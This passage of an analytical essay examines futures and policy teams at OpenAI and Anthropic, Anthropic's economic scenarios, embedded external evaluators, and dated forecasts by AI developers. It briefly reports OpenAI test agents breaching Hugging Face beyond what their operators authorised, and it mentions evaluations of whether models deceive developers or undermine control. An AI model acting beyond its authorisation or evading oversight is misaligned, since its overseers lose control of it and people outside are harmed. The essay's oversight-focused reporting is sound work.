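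Achiam then became Chief Futurist. His only named colleague was Jason Pruet, a physicist from the US national laboratories who had also worked for the Department of Energy and the intelligence services. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI. He wanted to warn people early about what might go wrong and to point out what was going right. One of his two themes was how AI might combine unexpectedly with other developments, as when the World Wide Web led to online shopping but also to guns that anyone could download and print. The other was test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer on a problem. It may change competition between companies and countries, because those who can afford more computing get better results from the same model.

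Achiam's introduction appeared in the newsletter of OpenAI's global affairs department, in an issue that also promoted a paper he had written with Pruet and two other colleagues. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security officials and examines how AI might affect military force and deterrence, the resources behind national power, and states' ability to understand and adapt to events. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, recommended the paper for its treatment of uncertainty. She wrote that experts disagree so widely about AI's future that the disagreement is itself a danger, because governments with different expectations may misjudge each other. She thought the countries that did best might be those that understood the range of possibilities early, not those that made the most accurate guess.

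Shell's planners defended their scenarios in much the same way, and Baker's version has the same drawback, because nobody can score a range of possibilities for accuracy. She also warned that governments that wait for certainty give their competitors time to adapt. That may be good advice, but OpenAI sells its models to governments and would benefit if they followed it.

Achiam held the post for about five months. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report, says he told colleagues that he would leave in July 2026, after nearly nine years at OpenAI. He did not give one specific reason. He planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major laboratories, and OpenAI had not named a successor. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists his exit with those of the head of ethics, the head of safety systems and a former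 leader of safety teams. Brundage published his reasons for leaving, but Achiam's are known only from reports of what he told colleagues, which are not enough to treat his departure as a protest.

A futures unit that lasts five or sixteen months is harder to hold accountable, because it will not be there to explain its predictions when they can be checked. Its work may continue under another name, as fast-growing companies reorganise constantly. Shell's scenario team came close to closure several times but survived, which is one reason historians can judge it.

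### The hire from the White House

Strategic Futures started the month Achiam left. Its head, Dean Ball, had been a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There he was the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. President Trump announced the plan on 23 July 2025. After leaving the government, Ball became a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. He joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026.

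Ball set out the team's remit in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The team reports to Kwon and covers catastrophic risk, the effect of AI on jobs, and relations between AI developers, governments and society. It also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The team works on proposals for legislation and on OpenAI's internal rules. Ball thinks the internal rules may matter more, because AI developers will shape or even make some of the most important decisions about governing AI. He expected to work with technical staff, lawyers, policy staff and the executive leadership, but did not mention the board, which Brundage had advised directly.

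The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on the US government, objected to the move and in August added Ball to its profile series, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Critics of such moves worry that an official may go easy on a future employer, and that the employer gains the official's contacts and knowledge. There is no public evidence that Ball went easy on OpenAI. By his account, he had been thinking about joining an AI developer for a few months when OpenAI approached him, so he would have started well after the plan came out. The concern about contacts and knowledge applies whatever his motives. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* observed that OpenAI, already better than its rivals at dealing with Washington, had gained "someone who knows government on their side".

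In *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), his old think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, called the appointment good news for "continued American leadership at the frontier". Ball remains a nonresident fellow there, so the foundation is not a neutral source. Kwon said that he and Ball would not always agree, "which is a good thing".

Ball's record is a better defence than either statement. Axios described him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. Before he took the job, he told Robert Wiblin that he worried about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reached a value of $50 trillion. Two months after he took it, he rejected the idea of AI as a race in an interview with Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, although the plan he had drafted for the White House was titled "Winning the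 Race". So he is willing to depart from a former employer's slogan, though that is easier than contradicting a current employer.

### The newsletter and the blog

Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, remains his own. Nobody at OpenAI approves or edits what he writes there, on X or in a book due in 2027, and he said he would not have taken the job otherwise. There are exceptions for lawsuits involving OpenAI, future products and other confidential plans. He would also, by his own choice, adopt a tone that suits his new role.

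The team's blog, *Intelligence Age*, appears on OpenAI's website. Ball (2026) began *Introducing Intelligence Age* with a disclaimer that the post gave his own views and not necessarily those of other employees or "of the organization as a whole", and that the same would generally apply to later posts. He did not say whether anyone at OpenAI approves posts before publication.

The newsletter's terms protect the author much better than a disclaimer, which makes clear whose opinion a post expresses but does not stop an employer from rejecting it. The newsletter's freedom still has limits. OpenAI faces lawsuits over copyright and harm to users, both of which an AI policy writer would normally want to discuss. The exception for confidential plans is reasonable, but most of what only insiders know is confidential, so Ball is freest to write about subjects that outsiders could also cover. Even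 with a promise about editing, he still depends on Kwon for his job.

The blog's disclaimer helps the company more than its staff. OpenAI can put an idea in front of officials and journalists, adopt it if they like it, and otherwise point out that it was one employee's opinion. But the disclaimer also helps staff publish. Brundage had trouble publishing partly because outsiders took so much interest in anything that came from OpenAI. If readers accept that a post does not commit the company, executives have less reason to block it. Central banks use disclaimers for the same purpose.

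The blog's disclaimer is a useful warning against treating a post as a promise by OpenAI, but it is easily lost when others repeat the argument. The Harvard student newspaper's headline about a lecture by Ball called him an "OpenAI Executive", and Berruezo's headline put the company's name in brackets after his. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI员工长文：AI 时代的文明岔路*, attributed another of the blog's essays to "OpenAI employees" in its headline, although the article explained the disclaimer.

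The blog's presentation makes it even harder to distinguish from OpenAI's official publications. Its name resembles the title of the company's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and *Intelligence Age* is a section of the company's newsroom, next to Global Affairs. According to a note under the first post, the team adopted the name to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, an unrelated nonprofit. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski call the blog a platform for "independent voices", but both work at OpenAI.

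Hall and Krueger disclosed in 2016 that Hall owned shares in Uber. Ball's announcement covers who controls his writing, but not his pay or whether he owns any part of OpenAI.

### What the team has argued

Ball's opening essay, dated 20 August 2026, is about concentration of power, which he considers the largest long-run risk from AI. He argues that governments have always needed many people to cooperate: soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out orders, and workers to earn taxable wages. This gave ordinary people bargaining power. If machines can fight, administer and produce most of a country's income, a government may no longer need that cooperation. People might still vote but lose their influence, because they could no longer make anyone respect their legal rights.

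Political scientists have made a similar argument about oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing citizens and tend to be less democratic, though scholars disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Oil states still need soldiers, but if Ball is right, advanced AI would end governments' need for both citizens' taxes and soldiers.

He thinks power can also be too dispersed, as in a world where any malicious person could easily do great harm to thousands of others. He looks to the American founders, who set ambitious people and institutions against each other so that none could dominate. His principles for the team include keeping individuals free to use AI, even if that means somewhat less security and growth, and limiting collective action to a small set of serious risks. He also wants "bounded legibility", meaning that actions by AI systems that could injure people or damage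 their property should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. He would still let people use AI anonymously in many settings, and he concedes that the principles are in tension.

Ball writes that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy. OpenAI is one of the few companies that could acquire the kind of power he fears, but the essay contains no specific proposal for limiting OpenAI. His preference for narrow collective action would suit a company that wants few rules, though his wish for laws that strengthen small organisations might not.

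He cites the recent breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as proof that AI agents can act in ways their operators did not authorise. A company's communications staff might have preferred to leave the incident out, but he did not write whose agents were involved. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), they were hundreds of OpenAI's own test agents.

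The next two essays were by Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski. In "The eternal complement", published on 1 October, they argue that ideas and the means to carry them out are complements, so that more of one makes the other more valuable. Galileo needed two lenses and a tube, whereas the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations. AI has so far made ideas easier to carry out. If it starts to produce discoveries faster than laboratories and factories can use them, the means to carry them out will be scarce. Like Shell's planners, Asirvatham and Mokski describe two possible futures without committing to either. In one, better reasoning replaces many experiments, and in the other, civilisation must keep building more equipment and infrastructure.

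They followed this on 28 October with "The future of the firm", about where AI will fit in a company's hierarchy. They ask whether companies will have more or less red tape, whether workers will gain or lose control over their work, whether firms will shrink, and whether pay will become more unequal. Ball had written in August that nobody could think clearly about the future balance of power without better ideas about how companies would change. He compared the change to the one brought by the railways, which had led to the modern corporation run by professional managers.

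### "The Silent Consensus"

Ball adapted the fourth essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), from a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October, and published it on 18 November with its own disclaimer. He began with what some people were calling "Black October", a wave of disclosures of serious software flaws that AI systems had found in core parts of the internet. He expected such emergencies to overlap and much AI policy to take shape during them, but his subject was the longer term.

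The consensus in his title is the AI industry's belief that machines will surpass people and gradually take over the running of companies and governments. He said people hold this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he told the audience that he despised the consensus. In his view, the industry had plenty of ambitious ideas about technology but no attractive picture of the institutions people would live under. He wanted people to use AI to extend their own abilities instead of handing over control.

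As evidence, Ball argued that someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, if told what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point against confident forecasts of rapid job losses. But Ball was guessing what other people would have predicted, and he cited no dated forecasts, at least in the Crimson's account. Slow displacement of workers so far is also weak evidence about systems that can do nearly everything a worker can, which is the case that worries the people he was criticising.

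He accepted that he might be wrong, and that many basic principles of liberalism might "have to go out the window" if companies run entirely by AI began to defeat human competitors. Outsiders could watch for this, but he gave no date or probability. His one plain forecast was that AI security incidents would get worse in "severity, scale, and speed" over the coming months and years. He set no threshold, so outsiders could eventually say whether the forecast was broadly right but could not score it.

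### The company's own statement

Twelve days after the essay, OpenAI published a position on the same subject, *People must remain in control of the future*, in the names of Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company itself. They wrote that AI should increase people's power and leave them in control of the future. They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

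Ball had written in August that human institutions should retain "primacy", and in October he rejected its "forfeiture". He may have influenced the company's statement, which would be a success for his team. Or he may have been expressing what its leaders already thought, since he had written before joining that he shared many of their objectives and values. His disclaimer was accurate either way. But "The Silent Consensus" was a fairly good guide to what OpenAI was about to say, and a regulator who read it as one man's opinion would have missed that.

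The disclaimer leaves OpenAI free to ignore Ball when they disagree. His first principle in August was that people should keep their autonomy in using AI, even when this means some loss of security or growth. That principle binds OpenAI only if his team writes it into the company's internal rules, and outsiders may not be able to see whether it has.

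## Anthropic: the Societal Impacts team and the Anthropic Institute

Clark and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 the nine members of its Societal Impacts team studied how people use Claude, the company's AI model. Their stated aim was to publish "inconvenient truths" about AI. In March 2026 Anthropic combined the team with two other research teams to form the Anthropic Institute.

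### An institute inside the company

Anthropic launched the Institute by combining Societal Impacts with the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and growth. It also planned new groups to work on forecasting AI progress and on AI and the legal system. Clark became the Institute's leader, with the title Head of Public Benefit. Korinek, who as an outside economist in 2025 had proposed studying taxes on AI, joined the staff on leave from the University of Virginia. Zoë Hitzig, another early hire, had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI.

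Anthropic gave its advocacy to a separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck, a former official at the White House National Security Council. Her team covers subjects on which the company already has positions, such as export controls, safety rules and electricity prices. Anthropic's researchers are further from the people who deal with governments than OpenAI's economists were, who reported to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. But the separation is not complete, because Anthropic has written that the Institute's economic model will inform "the policy ideas we propose".

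The Institute can also reach people with the power to overrule Anthropic's managers. Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. In a research agenda published in May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it expected the Institute's work to become an increasingly important input for the Trust. At OpenAI, Brundage advised the board directly, but that channel depended on his team, which OpenAI disbanded. The Trust should be a more durable audience because it is a standing body with a duty to the public. It also helped write the agenda, so it influences which questions the Institute studies.

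Anthropic wrote in the agenda that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". The company gave the example of research on cyber threats, which fed into Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers find them.

### What Anthropic still controls

Despite its name, the Anthropic Institute is an in-house unit. Anthropic funds it, employs its staff and owns the data they study. Clark would be hard to dismiss because he is a co-founder, but he presumably also owns a good deal of the company. That stake is about to matter more, since Anthropic spent the autumn preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic promised that the Institute would report "candidly" on what it learned, but did not explain in the announcement or the agenda who approves papers for release or what happens to findings the company dislikes.

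The agenda shows both independence and its limits. One question is whether AI companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads through each part of the economy, as central banks use interest rates to control inflation. Such control could reduce Anthropic's sales. Other questions concern how to rehearse for an "intelligence explosion" and who should have the power to slow one. But none of the economic questions is directly about the profits or market power of AI developers, although the agenda notes that a few companies dominate AI development. IBM's programme at Harvard had a similarly broad agenda, which made a result awkward for the company less likely.

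Anthropic justifies its in-house institute by arguing that the builders of frontier systems have information that nobody else has, and that good research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society needs close contact with those systems. There is plenty of truth in this. For example, outsiders could not have measured how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes.

The main drawback is that people discount even sound arguments from a developer, a problem Brundage described when he left OpenAI. The argument from access also supports a different remedy, giving the information to people outside the company. Anthropic has gone some way towards this by promising more detailed and more frequent data on how people use Claude. It also pays outside researchers to work with the Institute for four months at a time. But readers still cannot tell which findings Anthropic has chosen not to publish.

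### The economic scenarios

The Institute's most ambitious work so far is a model of the American economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues used it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) to describe three scenarios for 2030, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change.

In the model, every job is a bundle of tasks. A nurse draws blood, records vital signs, orders supplies and bathes patients. AI cannot bathe a patient, but it might record the vital signs by itself, which economists call automation, or help the nurse write discharge instructions, which they call augmentation. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients are most urgent. The model counts AI adoption separately each time a task is performed, since one hospital may use AI for a task that another still does by hand.

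Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. They assume that AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 percent of workers. The other group includes electricians and construction workers. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some cognitive workers have to look for jobs in that group. The division is crude. It counts registered nurses as cognitive workers, but Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive website that accompanies the paper, mentions nursing as a less exposed job that displaced programmers might take.

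Seven inputs define a scenario. The last column below gives the median answers from a survey that the Institute ran alongside the model.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of those for which people actually use it | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain on a task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
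| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 | Not asked, set to 25 |
| How well a displaced worker's job search works in the other group, compared with their own | 17% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Share of their missing staff that growing occupations try to hire each month | 10% | 25% | 50% | Not asked, set to 25% |

The first three inputs determine how much AI raises productivity. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of all tasks. The approximate gain for the whole economy is labour's share of income, times the share of tasks done with AI, times the gain per task:

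0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, the 57 percent gain in the table. The full simulation gives 3.1 percent, almost the same. Yet GDP ends up 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI, because higher returns attract investment that leaves the economy with 13.8 percent more capital. By ordinary growth accounting, this extra capital contributes about two thirds of the GDP gain. Korinek and colleagues assumed that investment would respond faster than Americans' past saving would suggest, because companies can finance computing hardware on world markets and build it in a year or two. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the GDP figure depend partly on continued spending on data centres.

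| Result for 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
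| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, a figure easily mistaken for the rate among all workers, which is about one in eight. Two delays cause this unemployment in the model. Cognitive wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so companies lay people off. Those people then struggle to get work in other occupations, which may require new skills. If wages fell faster, fewer people would lose their jobs, but those who kept them would earn less.

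In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would be without AI, so nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues did not play this down, even though an economist at an AI company might have been expected to.

Korinek and colleagues were also cautious with Anthropic's own numbers. They started from productivity gains of 35 to 57 percent, found in field trials and at leading firms, rather than from an earlier company analysis of conversations with Claude, which had implied that AI made people about five times as productive on the tasks in question. They did rely on Anthropic's usage data to estimate how many tasks AI affects today, and outsiders can't check that estimate as easily as the government statistics in the model.

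Recursive self-improvement has a small place in the model. AI speeds up research, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, because growth in the model increases research budgets but new ideas do not improve AI itself. Korinek and colleagues include any such improvement in the productivity gain they assume, and they describe their estimate of the effect on ideas as probably a lower bound. According to the website, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model therefore cannot be used to judge how likely self-improvement is, although it is the possibility that worries the Institute most.

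### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues wrote that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". Shell's planners took the same approach, so nobody can give either set a Brier score. The Institute's scenarios are easier to check than Shell's, because every input and result is a number with a date. By 2030 an outsider could measure how widely people use AI and whether labour's share fell as the model implies for that level of use. There will be little to check before then, because almost all the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027.

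The survey partly makes up for the missing probabilities. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match skilled professionals at each of eight tasks. It also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. Fifty-two percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40 percent expected it never would.

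The median respondent thought AI would manage six of the eight tasks. Korinek and colleagues counted all eight as 95 percent of cognitive work, which is 62.4 percent of employment, so the model's input is 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.624, or 44 percent. When they ran the model on the median answers, GDP came out about 10 percent higher than without AI and unemployment around 5 percent, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 and 4.6 percent. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

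This agreement is weaker than it looks. The economists set the inputs that the survey did not cover to the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the result toward that scenario. They also took the median of each question separately, so the typical respondent is a composite who may not resemble any actual person. Respondents disagreed widely on some questions. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time on a suitable task, and 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time. Many readers will still conclude that the middle scenario is the likely one, because it is in the middle and the public seems to agree with it.

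### Reviewers and the disclaimer

The website lists eighteen economists who read a draft, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, David Romer and Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI after complaining about its economic research. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Because of their comments, the model now lets capital owners take more of the gains and lets wages in the two groups of occupations diverge.

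Anthropic also listed the objections it had not resolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one already understated the evidence. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model does not follow individual workers, so it gives only a rough picture of what losing a job costs them. It also leaves out government responses, recessions, advanced robots, catastrophes and the demand created by building data centres.

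Few of the company papers from other industries included such a list. Uber's economists disclosed their ties to the company but did not publish their reviewers' unanswered criticisms. Publishing the objections lets readers decide how much weight to give the results, which is more useful than saying that experts reviewed the work.

According to its disclaimer, the paper presents the views of its authors, five economists, and "not necessarily" those of Anthropic or the Institute. It is less clear whose views the website presents. It covers the same model in the company's voice, always using "we", and credits Clark with having "provided direction throughout". A journalist who takes a number from the website is therefore quoting Anthropic, even if the same number appears in the economists' paper.

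### Measuring AI's part in AI research

The Institute has also published data on Anthropic itself. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The Institute warned that eight times was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code, not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI, though the Institute thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

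In May, METR (2026), the nonprofit that Cunningham joined, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

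A related dispute was about how much productivity gains speed up AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its progress, so either the staff had overestimated their gains or the company had underestimated the effect on progress.

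On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. Five days later the Institute published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers three things outsiders would need to know to check whether such a slowdown was happening.

1. AI-led research. The Institute estimated how much AI research and development (R&D) AI does itself. It distinguished work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads, meaning that it makes the more consequential decisions. Claude led 26 percent of the work, as Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported.
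2. Oversight of AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and often pass parts of them to other agents. The measurement concerns how well Anthropic's staff can watch what agents do on the company's systems and step in.
3. Allocation of compute, the calculation that AI research runs on. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

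The 6 percent figure is probably the closest the Institute has come to publishing a finding inconvenient for Anthropic, because critics can easily hold it against a developer that presents itself as putting safety first.

The Institute argued that developers should "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the Institute as saying it included compute because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify. This is true of total compute, because an inspector can count the chips and electricity used. The share spent on safety work is harder to verify, because it depends on how Anthropic classifies each experiment, and much research could go in either category. A single week may also be unrepresentative. The share of work that AI leads is the hardest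 of the three to check from outside, since it depends on judging who made a decision.

Anthropic said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down. They might shift because behaviour changed or because companies had a new reason to classify work differently, and an outsider could not tell which from the published figures alone. Anthropic's answer was to have independent evaluators check the figures.

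### Outsiders with inside access

AI developers had long let outside groups test finished models shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, argues that this is not enough. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, pointed to the breach at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, which happened well before any final version existed, so testing that version could not have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models internally. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators inside the company, with the same access as an employee.

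Anthropic announced an arrangement with independent evaluators on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators needed expertise and independence, and should not hold Anthropic shares or depend on the company for money. METR sent six people, who received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

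Anthropic also changed its rules on publishing METR's reviews. Previously it could veto a review altogether. Now it has no veto but can still require redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the earlier terms and discloses them at the top. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, and its comments led only to small changes.

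Under the new arrangement, METR spent about 11 weeks from mid-August studying internal data on Anthropic's models, compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this speedup is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

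In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it disagreed with its host on an important point, judging that those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. An Institute employee might have reached the same view, but outsiders would have had no way to know whether the company had allowed it to be published.

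METR also worked under considerable limits. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, because METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses. It does accept free usage and access to their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Like Uber's offer of exclusive data, these benefits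 are an inducement, though a smaller one, since a group that assesses AI companies needs to be invited back.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions if it could not have happened without them. Mowshowitz also wanted Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then read the evidence without publishing it, which would address the worry about competitors.

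How secret such data needs to be also depends on what rivals do. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of his company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of using loss to set common limits on development but listed three drawbacks, including that the measure ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone would therefore miss any progress in that stage. Neither man works in a policy unit, and Anthropic released its curve in response to a rival's disclosure before its Institute had published the data.

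OpenAI announced its own evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks on site |
| Subject | Risks across the company, including AI-driven research | Whether models try to undermine attempts to control them | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
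| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas | Limited to agreed areas |
| Company's power over publication | Can require redactions, but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators but had not kept Altman's 12 September promise to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's agreements with them give much less access, but may still satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge by AI companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

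Apollo had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which proved valuable almost at once. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described OpenAI's agreement to this as essential to the pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. If Apollo had not been free to disclose these limits, readers might have taken an inconclusive report in the spring as reassurance.

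METR has a similar right at Anthropic. It can disclose that the company made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on them. Anthropic did not mention such a right for the Institute's staff when it launched the Institute or when it published the research agenda.

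## Forecasts made inside AI developers, checked against events

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming with numbers and dates, so outsiders could check the forecasts decades later. People working at AI developers have also made dated forecasts, and some of those dates have already passed.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018, OpenAI | Training compute could go on doubling every 3.4 months | "Several more years" | Growth slowed to a doubling every 5.2 months |
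| March 2023, OpenAI | Language models could affect at least half the tasks of 19% of American workers | No date | Nobody can score it, but young workers have lost ground in the jobs it rated most exposed |
| March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025, Anthropic | "Powerful AI" will exist | Early 2027 | Open, partly fulfilled |
| May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | 2026 to 2030 | Open, but the decline so far is far too slow |
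| Autumn 2025, OpenAI | An automated "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own metrics |
| Autumn 2025, OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |

### Training compute

In 2018 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI. He and his colleague Danny Hernandez estimated the compute behind well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and risen more than 300,000-fold in all. Growth at that rate comes to

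2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5 times in one year

2^(60/3.4) ≈ 205,000 times in five years

Amodei and Hernandez wrote that, with enough economic incentive, the growth in compute could continue "for several more years", and that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop "in the short term". They also warned that no one could tell from past trends how long it would last. This is too hedged to be a point forecast, but a fair test is whether compute kept doubling at about the same pace for several years after May 2018.

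The 2018 trend did not continue. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. At that rate, it would grow about 3,100-fold in five years, one sixty-fifth of the increase the 2018 trend implied.

OpenAI's series included game-playing programs and Epoch AI's does not, so it helps to measure growth in both from the same system. OpenAI's figures imply that training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is roughly 3,000 times as many, whereas the 2018 trend would have produced a more than 100-million-fold increase. The trend seems to have broken soon after OpenAI described it, and fast growth resumed around 2020 at a lower rate than before.

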